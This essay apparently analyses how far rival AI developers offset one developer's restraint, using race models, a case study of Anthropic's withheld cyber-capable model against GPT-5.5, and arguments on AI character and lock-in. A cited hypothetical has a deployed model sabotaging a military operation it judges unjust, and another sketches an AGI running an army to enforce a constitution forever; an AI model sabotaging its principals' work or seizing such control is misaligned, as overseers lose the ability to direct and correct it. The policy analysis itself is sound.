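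The five firms can show how large these reactions might be. Let V be the value of the prize, h the firm's own rate of success and a the combined rate of its rivals. Suppose that a rate of h costs c × h², so that going twice as fast costs four times as much, and ignore interest. The firm's chance of winning is h/(a + h). If it pays at the start, it chooses h to maximise

V × h/(a + h) − c × h².

If it pays every year, it expects to do so for 1/(a + h) years, and maximises

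(V × h − c × h²)/(a + h).

With n identical firms, the equilibrium rates are

- paying at the start: h² = V(n − 1)/(2cn²)
- paying every year: h = V(n − 1)/(c(2n − 1)).

If the prize in each case is set so that five firms have a rate of 0.1 each, the expected wait is 2 years. When one firm is removed, the remaining firms speed up by about 8 per cent if they pay at the start. The expected wait rises to 2.3 years, and the offset is 0.33. If they pay every year, they slow down by about 4 per cent, the wait rises to 2.6 years, and the offset is −0.14.

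So changing only how firms pay changes the sign of the offset. Neither version comes close to full replacement, which would need the other four firms to speed up by 25 per cent. In Loury's model, losing a firm always causes some delay, whatever numbers are used, because the first success comes earlier when more firms compete, even though each spends less.

A firm's reaction also depends on its size. In Loury's model, the reaction reverses if the firm's own rate exceeds its rivals' combined rate plus the interest rate. A dominant developer would therefore slow down when a small rival dropped out, although smaller developers would normally speed up.

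AI developers have both upfront and ongoing costs. A data centre already built resembles the budgets in Loury's race, while salaries and rented chips are more like the continuous spending in Lee and Wilde's. Both models compare races after every firm has fully adjusted, but a company may not be able to get more chips during a rival's three-month pause. The firms in these models also don't bargain with each other. A real developer can offer to make its pause conditional on its rivals pausing too, which changes what those rivals gain by hurrying.

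### When safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams go faster by taking fewer precautions rather than by spending more money. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise it causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

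When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins. It chooses a safety level that rises with its capability lead over the second team, Δ. This level is Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it.

Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and enmity is 1, meaning that each team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The leader takes a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. A campaigner then persuades the leader to raise its safety level to 0.4, which lowers its score (capability minus safety) to 0.5. The second team can now win with a safety level just under 0.1, and it chooses to do so. The campaign has therefore raised the chance of disaster from 70 per cent to above 90 per cent.

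If she persuades the leader to withdraw completely, the second team has a lead of 0.1 over the third, and the chance of disaster is again 90 per cent. But if the third team's capability were only 0.1, the second team would have a lead of 0.5 and could be more careful than the original leader. The chance of disaster would then fall to 50 per cent. So the effect of removing the leader depends on the gap between the two teams behind it. In the original case, persuading the second team to withdraw is safer, because it gives the leader a lead of 0.4 and lowers the chance of disaster to 60 per cent.

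Less enmity also helps. If e were 0.5, the original leader could raise its safety level to 0.6 before the second team wanted to overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging.

They also found, to their surprise, that the race is safest when no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Every team then chooses the same level of safety, μ/(en), where n is the number of teams and μ is the highest capability a team can have (if μ/(en) exceeds 1, they choose full safety). If μ and e are both 1, five teams choose a safety level of 0.2 and four choose 0.25. When one of the five withdraws, the others therefore become more careful, and the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 75 per cent. If capabilities are public and the other values stay the same, five teams face an average risk of about 83 per cent.

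This model does not include a timeline, so it can't show how much delay a withdrawal would cause. It also assumes that a team can become safer only by slowing down, which rules out safety research that lets teams take the same precautions with less loss of speed. The paper mentions other simplifications, including that every team feels the same enmity towards every other and that all teams move straight to equilibrium.

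Like the research races, the model also assumes that whoever finishes first wins everything. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that this is false for most technologies. No country shut others out of electricity by developing it first. When the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies had slightly worse planes, but when it built nuclear weapons, they had nothing comparable. The post argues that AI will probably resemble the bomber unless some system can improve its own intelligence so fast that a small lead becomes insurmountable. If coming second is nearly as good as coming first, a rival gains less by cutting precautions to overtake. It can still gain customers by moving faster, so this weakens the case for a desperate reaction more than the case for an ordinary commercial one.

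### What followers learn from the leader

In the models discussed so far, rivals react to a developer's pace but learn nothing from its work. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI knowledge leaks so easily that a leader that speeds up often speeds up its followers too. Their paper is about the United States and China, but several of its examples involve companies. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Some developers also use distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of a rival's models. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

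A leader can help its rivals even when it keeps its methods secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. Researchers had long suspected that this approach would work, and o1 showed that it did. Other companies then knew where to put their effort, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

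If followers depend on the leader in this way, they should slow down when it does. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a developer with a two-month lead that pauses for six months, half of the rival's pace comes from following the leader. The rival catches up after two months. It then has nobody to follow, so it makes only two months' worth of progress in the remaining four. The frontier ends up four months late instead of two, and the offset falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

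The figure of one half is invented, and the o1 example doesn't supply a better one. It shows that DeepSeek followed quickly, but not how much longer DeepSeek would have taken if OpenAI had kept o1 to itself. That difference is the extra delay a pause would gain by reducing spillovers.

Some leads depend very little on secrecy or on having an idea first. Arbel and Tokson point to stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades because rivals lacked the factories, capital and practical know-how. A developer whose lead comes from having more chips is in a similar position. Its followers don't depend on its ideas, so its pause would slow them less.

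The effect on rivals also depends on the form of the restraint. A developer that trains a model but doesn't release it prevents rivals from distilling it, and may keep them from learning that a new method works. Releasing the model without publishing the method prevents neither.

### An experiment with paired players

Most evidence about how people behave in such a race comes from theory, but in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play one for money. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved it forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one.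 Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Players also earned a few points in every round, always more for choosing Unsafe than for choosing Safe. But choosing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied faced this risk, which was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

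These rules determine whether one player's restraint gives the other a reason to hold back. The table shows a player's expected points when both players make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

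When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, Unsafe is better whatever the other player does. At 60 and 90 per cent, each player does best by matching the other. In those groups the choices are complements, and a player who could count on the other being Safe would have a good reason to be Safe too. (Players can also open with Unsafe and then copy each other. Once that is possible, the Safe outcome is no longer stable at 60 per cent.)

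Players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at both 60 and 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that a separate test of their appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

In analyses that the researchers hadn't planned, a player was more likely to choose Unsafe if the opponent had just done so, by enough to raise an even chance to about 70 per cent. Players who treated their choices as complements would behave this way, but some pairs may just have been more reckless than others. The link was weaker in an analysis that allowed for this. For a player whose own last move was Safe, the opponent's Unsafe move would raise an even chance to about 57 per cent, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical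 significance.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, which gives the paper its title, is weaker still. When both players had last chosen Safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for the player's first move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

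Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations don't show that one player's move caused the other's. Their players also had less to fear from each other than AI developers do. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so a player could lose a £2 prize to a reckless opponent but wouldn't share in a disaster, as a reckless AI company's rivals might. Players also couldn't stop, because even the most cautious choice moved them forward one step a round. The results therefore bear more on a developer that takes extra precautions than on one that pauses.

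## Cases in which one developer held back

How long a developer can pause before a rival overtakes it depends on its lead, which outsiders can estimate. Epoch AI combines each model's scores on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model ranks highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the lead for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Since then, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median model has kept it for about seven weeks, according to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (The Decoder). OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026).

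Suppose a company with a seven-week lead stops for six months and its closest rival carries on as before. In the pause model, the frontier is delayed by seven weeks and the offset is about 0.73.

The time a model holds the record can understate its developer's lead, though, because the developer may end it by releasing something better. It is a fair estimate of the developer's lead on release day only when a rival ends it. OpenAI set a record with o1-mini in September 2024 and broke it with o1 in December. The next company on Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models is Google, at the end of March 2025, so OpenAI had been ahead for six and a half months. Google then led for 16 days, until OpenAI released o3.

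A developer also uses up its lead while it waits. If a release puts it seven weeks ahead and it decides three weeks later to pause, it has four weeks of that lead left.

When developers' scores are close, it can be unclear who is leading. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026, a score of 158.2. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark had 155.1. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Meta was less than three months behind OpenAI on these figures. But the uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 alone runs from 155.4 to 165.8, which is about nine months of progress.

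### How far behind the open models are

Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' parameters so that anyone can download and run them. The developer of such an open-weight model can't monitor or cut off someone who runs a copy on their own computers. If a company withholds a capability to keep it from criminals, an open-weight model with the same capability may therefore undermine that decision more than a rival's commercial product would.

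In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on its index since January. At its average pace, the frontier takes nearly seven months to rise 8 points, so the lag looks longer in points than in dates. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, less than a closed model Google had released five months earlier.

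Later estimates are mostly longer, but they cover narrower subjects. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in July and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months in September for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and six to seven months in October for hacking. These figures don't show that the gap widened during the year, because the tests differ.

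The true gap could be larger than most published figures. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests, which developers can prepare for, with private ones, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from poor hosting by the outside companies that run open-weight models for private testing, which can make a model look worse than it is. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's four-month estimate, the real lag would be nearly eight months.

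### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public. In Anthropic's tests, the model had found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that these skills are useful to people defending software but could also speed up attacks. The company's safety policy didn't require it to restrict the model, but because of this risk it offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

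How much competitors offset this restraint depends on what Anthropic withheld, who else could supply it, how soon they did, and whether the substitute was the same in the way that mattered.

Anthropic withheld the model from the public, but its own staff had been using an early version since 24 February, so the decision needn't have slowed the company's research. It also didn't plan to withhold such models permanently. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, quotes the company's announcement, which says that it eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of this class safely. Anthropic first had to build safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs, which it planned to test on a less dangerous model. Willison thought the extra time for defenders was a reasonable trade-off.

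At the time of the announcement, Mythos Preview was the only model AISI had tested that had taken full control of "The Last Ones", a simulated company network built by AISI. Taking full control requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended one.

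OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement. When AISI tested it on the same network, it also finished in three of ten attempts.

That looks like almost complete replacement in just over two weeks, and it is good evidence that a capable rival existed. Two companies made an unusually large jump in hacking ability in the same month, so a model with similar abilities would probably have arrived that spring even if Anthropic had never built Mythos Preview. We can't infer much about how rivals react, however, because a company can't plan, train and test a frontier model in sixteen days. OpenAI must have been developing GPT-5.5 before Anthropic's announcement. It may have brought the release forward a little in response, or delayed it to add safeguards, but the date alone doesn't show whether it did either.

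### Whether GPT-5.5 was the same

The tie at three out of ten ended in May, when AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better than the version AISI had tested in April. The table compares GPT-5.5 with this newer version, except in the last row.

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Six longest tasks in a set of shorter hacking tests | Solved all six every time | Solved five every time, and the sixth every time once testers lifted a limit on the length of its work |
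| "The Last Ones" | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network | 3 of 10 attempts | 0 of 10 attempts |
| Public access in April 2026 | None | General release with safeguards |

Ten attempts are too few to be sure of a difference. If both models were equally good at "The Last Ones", a gap as large as six against three would turn up about 37 per cent of the time. The shorter tasks are even less informative, because both models solve nearly all of them and would score about the same even if their abilities were very different.

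Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, including some newer and harder ones, to try to get around this. On the combined index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The ranges are wide (3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview, 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5), but Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. It thinks people who called the two models equal had often relied on an earlier version of Mythos Preview or on tests that were too easy.

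That may explain why an unnamed source familiar with OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber put it roughly on a par with Mythos in Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). OpenAI didn't expect the Cyber version to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5.

Mythos Preview's advantage is much less clear in finding flaws, which an attacker must do before exploiting them. Epoch AI cites a claim by AISLE, a security start-up, that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate its model. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the tools the project already had. Epoch AI thinks that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's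 advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

Anthropic therefore withheld at least two skills, which were replaceable to different degrees. People could already use other models to find many flaws, but they would have had a harder time getting exploits of the same quality.

### What the public could use

OpenAI also restricted GPT-5.5, so it wasn't a substitute for unrestricted access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Anyone could use the ordinary model with standard safeguards. Vetted defenders got a version that refused fewer security requests. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive, was for specialised work by people protecting critical infrastructure, who faced closer identity checks.

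In OpenAI's examples of the difference, the ordinary model was asked to write an attack on a known flaw in a popular web library and either refused or offered a harmless alternative. The version for vetted defenders wrote the attack but wouldn't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking live websites and tried it out on a vulnerable test service. OpenAI chose these examples itself, and they don't show how hard it is to trick the ordinary model into helping.

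AISI's tests on simulated networks measure what a model can do when someone directs it to attack, not what an ordinary subscriber can get it to do. If OpenAI's safeguards worked, the public would not have gained the ability that Anthropic was worried about, even if GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had scored the same.

OpenAI may have been cautious because it saw the same danger as Anthropic, rather than because Anthropic influenced it. OpenAI says that conversations with cybersecurity and national security leaders in government and business informed its approach, and Anthropic was also dealing with governments.

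Anthropic was the first company to offer the public a model of the same class. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Like the later 5.2 version, Fable 5 shares its underlying model with a restricted product, in this case Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 passes risky requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

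On a test of complete attacks that Epoch AI includes in its index, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6 per cent of runs and Mythos 5 in 36.7 per cent. Passing a request from Mythos 5 to Opus 4.8 therefore reduces the help an attacker could get if Opus 4.8's own safeguards fail, but doesn't eliminate it.

These dates allow a rough estimate of the offset. Suppose that Anthropic would otherwise have released Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April, with some safeguards. The decision to hold back then delayed public access to a model of that class by 63 days. If GPT-5.5 was a full substitute, the public had an equivalent for 47 of those days, and the offset was about 0.75. If it wasn't a substitute at all, because it was worse at writing exploits, the offset was 0. An estimate near the top of that range might be reasonable for general usefulness, since GPT-5.5 was at least as good as anything else the public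 could buy, but the estimate for exploits should be lower.

Neither number applies to unrestricted access, which Anthropic and OpenAI both still withheld after June.

### What defenders did with the time

A delay is more useful if people take advantage of it, as Anthropic's partners did. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed each month. The number was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above in May. In June it reached about 1,500, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview.

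Some of that increase would have happened with weaker models, because Anthropic also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. A company that spends far more on looking for flaws will find more of them with almost any competent tool. The figures show that defenders were busy during the delay, but not how many of the flaws they would have missed without Mythos Preview.

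The value of the delay also depends on the choice of partners. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that for most of its partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Fixing one flaw in such code can protect far more people than fixing one in a small company's website. GPT-5.5's arrival in April couldn't cancel this benefit, as long as the partners fixed the flaws before attackers found them.

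But a fix doesn't protect users until they install it, and attackers can use a published fix as a clue to where the flaw is. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the update containing them reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If defenders find flaws faster than they can deliver updates, some of their work may help attackers who have a good enough model.

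People can use GLM-5.3 without permission from OpenAI or Anthropic. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when Z.ai released it in June, but CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. By October, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Counting back from mid-October gives a date between mid-March and mid-April. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview within that range, on 7 April, so the estimate is too coarse to show whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with it.

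If GLM-5.3 had caught up, Anthropic's restraint would have delayed unrestricted public access to this level of skill by about half a year, and if it hadn't, the delay was still going on. Either way, the delay was much longer than the sixteen days that a comparison with GPT-5.5 suggests.

### Interruptions after the public release

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all its customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it for tasks such as identifying software flaws. The company called the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's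 position.

The government relaxed the controls about two weeks later, and Anthropic announced on 30 June that it was restoring Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Anthropic held back under a government order rather than by choice, but the same questions about replaceability apply. Opus 4.8 stayed on sale throughout, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April. If officials were mainly worried about people using AI to find software flaws, the order probably achieved little, because older models were already good at finding them. It achieved more if users who bypassed the safeguards could also get exploits as good as Mythos 5's. Like voluntary restraint, an order to one company doesn't bind its rivals, although a government can give them the same order.

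The suspension was also too short to reveal much about competitors. In those weeks, a rival might have won some of Anthropic's customers, but it couldn't have trained a new model in response.

Later in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI also chose to pause some of their testing and releases. By mid-November, Google was ahead of both in Arena's user votes, but third behind them on Artificial Analysis's tests.

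Neither ranking measures an offset. If Google was one month behind on Artificial Analysis's tests but would have been three months behind without the pauses, it would rank third either way. Google's success on Arena may have been due to models whose release it had planned long before either company paused. To tell whether the pauses contributed, one would need Google's release schedule from before them and some idea of what Anthropic and OpenAI would otherwise have released, which even those companies can only guess.

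## What a competitor would not reproduce

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and the two models were about equally good at attacking AISI's simulated network. So a rival can match a capability quickly, but the two models might still respond differently if asked for help with a coup.

*The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI is managing the creation of a new army regiment, and the general in charge tells it to make the regiment loyal to him alone and capable of breaking the law. One possible AI complies because its developer gave it no rule against doing so. Another recognises that he is planning a coup, refuses and reports him. The two AIs could be equally good at organising regiments, and their developers could have released them on the same day.

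If the developer of the AI that refuses had never existed, the army would have bought an equally capable AI from another company, and that AI might have obeyed the general. How replaceable a developer is therefore depends on which of its choices is being considered. Competitors could easily supply the same organising ability, but they might not supply an AI that refuses to help with coups.

If the general can choose which AI manages his project, however, he will choose the obedient one, and the company that sells it to him will cancel the effect of the refusal without copying anything. The refusal works if the army has already built its systems around the AI that refuses, if the general doesn't know in advance how that AI will respond, or if every other AI on sale would refuse too.

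### Four requests to a developer

A rival can cancel the effect of a developer's choice by doing what the developer won't do, or by serving the people who dislike the choice. How much of the effect it can cancel depends on what the campaigner asks for.

If someone persuades the company to pause a training run for longer than its lead, a rival overtakes it and makes up part of the delay. The rival's progress doesn't undo the work the company does during the pause. If the company's testers find a fault in how its models follow instructions, for example, the company can still fix it after the rival has caught up. But the most capable model now belongs to the rival and has the rival's values, so a pause can change which values the most capable model has even when it hardly delays progress in capabilities.

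She might instead ask the company to refuse a customer, such as a police force that wants to identify protesters. This is also restraint, but other companies can cancel its effect more easily than that of a pause, because the customer needs only one willing seller. If four other companies could do the work and each independently has a one-half chance of refusing, the chance that all four refuse is only one in sixteen. The refusal may still delay the customer or leave it with a worse product. It also achieves more if the other companies are likely to refuse for the same reason, because their decisions are then correlated.

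A change to a model's stated values is a content choice. Anthropic publishes a constitution and OpenAI publishes a model spec, each describing how the company's models should behave. If Anthropic adds a rule against helping with coups to its constitution, OpenAI doesn't remove a similar rule from its model spec in response. Rivals can offset the change only by winning over some of Anthropic's users, and most people don't choose an AI based on what it would do in a coup.

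So far she has won a change to a document, and the company still has to train a model that behaves accordingly. How long the change lasts depends partly on how the company makes it. MacAskill and Davidson count a model's standing instructions and output filters as part of its character, along with what it learned in training. An engineer can delete a line from the standing instructions in an afternoon, whereas changing what a model learned usually means training it again.

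Finally, she might ask the company to publish evidence that its systems are dangerous. A competitor can dispute the evidence or stay silent about its own, but it can't make people forget what they have read. The evidence is replaceable only if someone else would have found and published it. For a model on public sale that is quite likely, since outside testers can examine it. It is much less likely for a model that only the company's own staff can use, or for a fault that shows up only in training records. (Publishing can also help rivals if, like the release of o1, it shows them that a new method works.)

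Rivals can usually cancel restraint more easily than a content choice, but not always. A model's refusal to help the general is a content choice, yet he can turn to a rival, just as the police force does when a company refuses it. A model that gives its users more honest advice is harder to get around because few of them are trying to avoid that advice.

### Contingency

People who study the history of technology also ask what would have happened without a particular inventor. According to Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable*, several inventors in England and America came up with the typewriter at the same time, five people invented the electric telegraph, and two scientists independently predicted the existence of Neptune in 1846. If one of the typewriter's inventors had never worked on it, the world would still have had typewriters. But it might not have had the QWERTY keyboard,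 because nobody else had a particular reason to put the letters in that order.

Kelly chose discoveries that people made more than once, so his list can't show how common such discoveries are. But it suggests why someone might think a powerful technology will arrive whatever any one company does. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, titled a post about its own work "The future of AI is already written". Drago's *Technocalvinism* disputes this and argues that people have steered technology before. Even if Mechanize is right that automation is coming, the automated workers' values could still depend on who builds them.

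MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to measure how much of a feature of the world is due to one event. Let T be how long the feature lasts if the event happens, and V the total value it contributes. Let ΔT and ΔV be the differences that the event makes to them, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Then

- significance = ΔV/ΔT, the value per unit of added time
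- persistence = T, how long the feature lasts
- contingency = ΔT/T, the share of that time which is due to the event.

The product of these is ΔV, the value that the event adds. Contingency is 1 if the feature wouldn't have existed without the event and 0 if it would have lasted just as long anyway.

This is the replaceability argument applied to history. In the campaigner's original case, the company's release would have given the public the capability for all twelve months, but the rival's release gave it to them for ten anyway. Only two months of access depended on the company's release, so the contingency of public access on that release is 2/12, or about 0.17, which is 1 minus the offset of 0.83.

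Over a century, the same two months give a contingency of 2/1,200, or less than 0.002. Now suppose that the company's model would also have led people to expect that AIs report anyone planning a coup, that this expectation would have lasted for the whole century, and that no rival would have created it. Its contingency on the same release is 1. If there was a 25 per cent chance that a rival would have created the same expectation at the same time, the contingency is 0.75. (When outcomes are uncertain, MacAskill and colleagues use expected durations.)

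These definitions work best for events that make something last longer. If people would have used an AI adviser for twenty years anyway, and a campaign only makes its advice more honest, ΔT is zero and the formula for significance divides by zero. MacAskill and colleagues also give an alternative that works in this case, with significance defined as V/T and contingency as ΔV/V.

The two definitions of contingency can give different answers even when both apply. In the paper's example, a feature contributes 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. Without the event, the feature would have been present only in the middle two periods, so the event adds the first and the last. This adds 9 of the 15 units of value under either definition, but contingency is 0.5 on the first, which measures the share of the feature's duration due to the event, and 0.6 on the alternative, which measures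 the share of its value.

### Whether competition would remove the differences

A content choice made today may make little difference to the eventual outcome if something later pushes every developer towards the same values. MacAskill and Davidson regard this as the main objection to working on AI character, and they identify two forces that might cause such convergence.

Competition may force companies to sell similar models to survive, since customers may leave a model that refuses too much and armies may insist on one that never refuses. Or companies may let each customer adjust a model's character, in which case the customer's values matter more than the developer's.

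Instructions from users also limit how much an AI's character matters. Someone determined to seize power will ignore an AI's objections, trick it, or split the plan into tasks that look harmless. Character hardly matters for work with a single correct answer, such as a calculation.

MacAskill and Davidson accept that both forces narrow the range of characters a developer can choose, but think a lot of room remains. Many users don't know exactly what they want. Someone who asks an AI how to vote may have only weak views on the question and would be content with several quite different kinds of answer. Companies with very different cultures also survive in the same market, and there may be only one or a few leading AI companies when it matters most.

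They say that Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ in meaningful ways, but they don't measure the differences. Users will have noticed differences in tone, but these are poor evidence that the models would treat a general differently.

Their best reply is that customers can't reward or punish an AI for its behaviour in a rare event, such as a constitutional crisis, if there hasn't been one, so a developer can prepare it for a crisis at almost no commercial cost. Yet one decision in a crisis can matter a great deal. In 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow ordered special forces to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed.

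A developer also knows least about how its model will behave in rare events. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would kill everyone, argue that the way a mind was trained reveals little about what it will want in other circumstances (summarised in Hanson, 2025, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*). If they are right, two companies with very different constitutions could produce systems that are indifferent to both documents, and it would hardly matter which company led. MacAskill and Davidson are more hopeful. They report hearing from alignment researchers that good character training also improves models' behaviour in new situations, but they cite no study.

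Early choices might also last because they change what people expect of AI. If the first widely used AIs have ethical commitments, users may be horrified by one that helps with something vile. If the first AIs help with anything legal, users may come to see an AI as a tool and resent one that objects. MacAskill and Davidson think that either expectation could become stable and that companies and regulators would then adapt to it. Competition would still make companies more alike, but what they converged on would depend on which kind of AI came first.

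Governments could remove the differences between developers more thoroughly than customers could. No government will want an AI that might try to overthrow it, and once AIs are capable of that, governments will make demands of every developer they can reach. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that disputes like the one over Anthropic's limits on military use make nationalisation plausible. A government that took over several laboratories could train all their models to one specification, and the companies' earlier differences would remain only where officials had no preference.

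A government has strong reason to insist that AIs refuse to help a disloyal general stage a coup, but much less reason to insist that they refuse the head of state. If one developer trains its models to refuse the general, other companies would soon have to do the same. They are less likely to train their models to refuse an illegal order from the president, and the government is more likely to punish a developer that does.

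MacAskill and Davidson describe a scenario in which a company trains a model with an exemplary character, the armed forces adopt it, and the model sabotages an operation that it reasonably believes to be unjust. The president calls it an ideological weapon and replaces it with a competitor's model that simply follows instructions. In their better scenario, the model helps with the operation because it has clear rules about military work, which both political parties helped write and people have tested in public. They recommend settling such rules with powerful institutions in advance. The company would have to give up some of its aims for the model, but it would be less likely to be replaced by a developer that shares none of them.

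### Why the leader's identity could matter for a long time

Most differences between companies disappear eventually, as the companies change or go out of business. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how a difference between AI systems might last much longer. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) builds on their work.

By one definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if people could not have predicted its long-run outcome beforehand, and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. The feature can still change. If one country came to dominate the world, its form of government might change many times, but the range of likely futures would already be narrower.

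Values have changed throughout history partly because powerful people die and can't fully control their successors. An AI system could get around this. Suppose a dominant power wants to enforce a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it, then puts the AGI in charge of the robots and AIs that serve as its army and police. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all. As the working AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal. Forethought compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means.

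A developer whose lead is seven weeks may seem an unlikely candidate for dominating the world. But the same lead is worth more when progress is faster. If capability doubles every year, a developer two months ahead is about 12 per cent more capable than its rival. If capability doubles every month, it is four times as capable. Forethought expects something like this in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so fast that the rate of progress itself keeps rising. (This assumes that the rival stays two months behind. If the leader's ideas leak, the rival may do better.)

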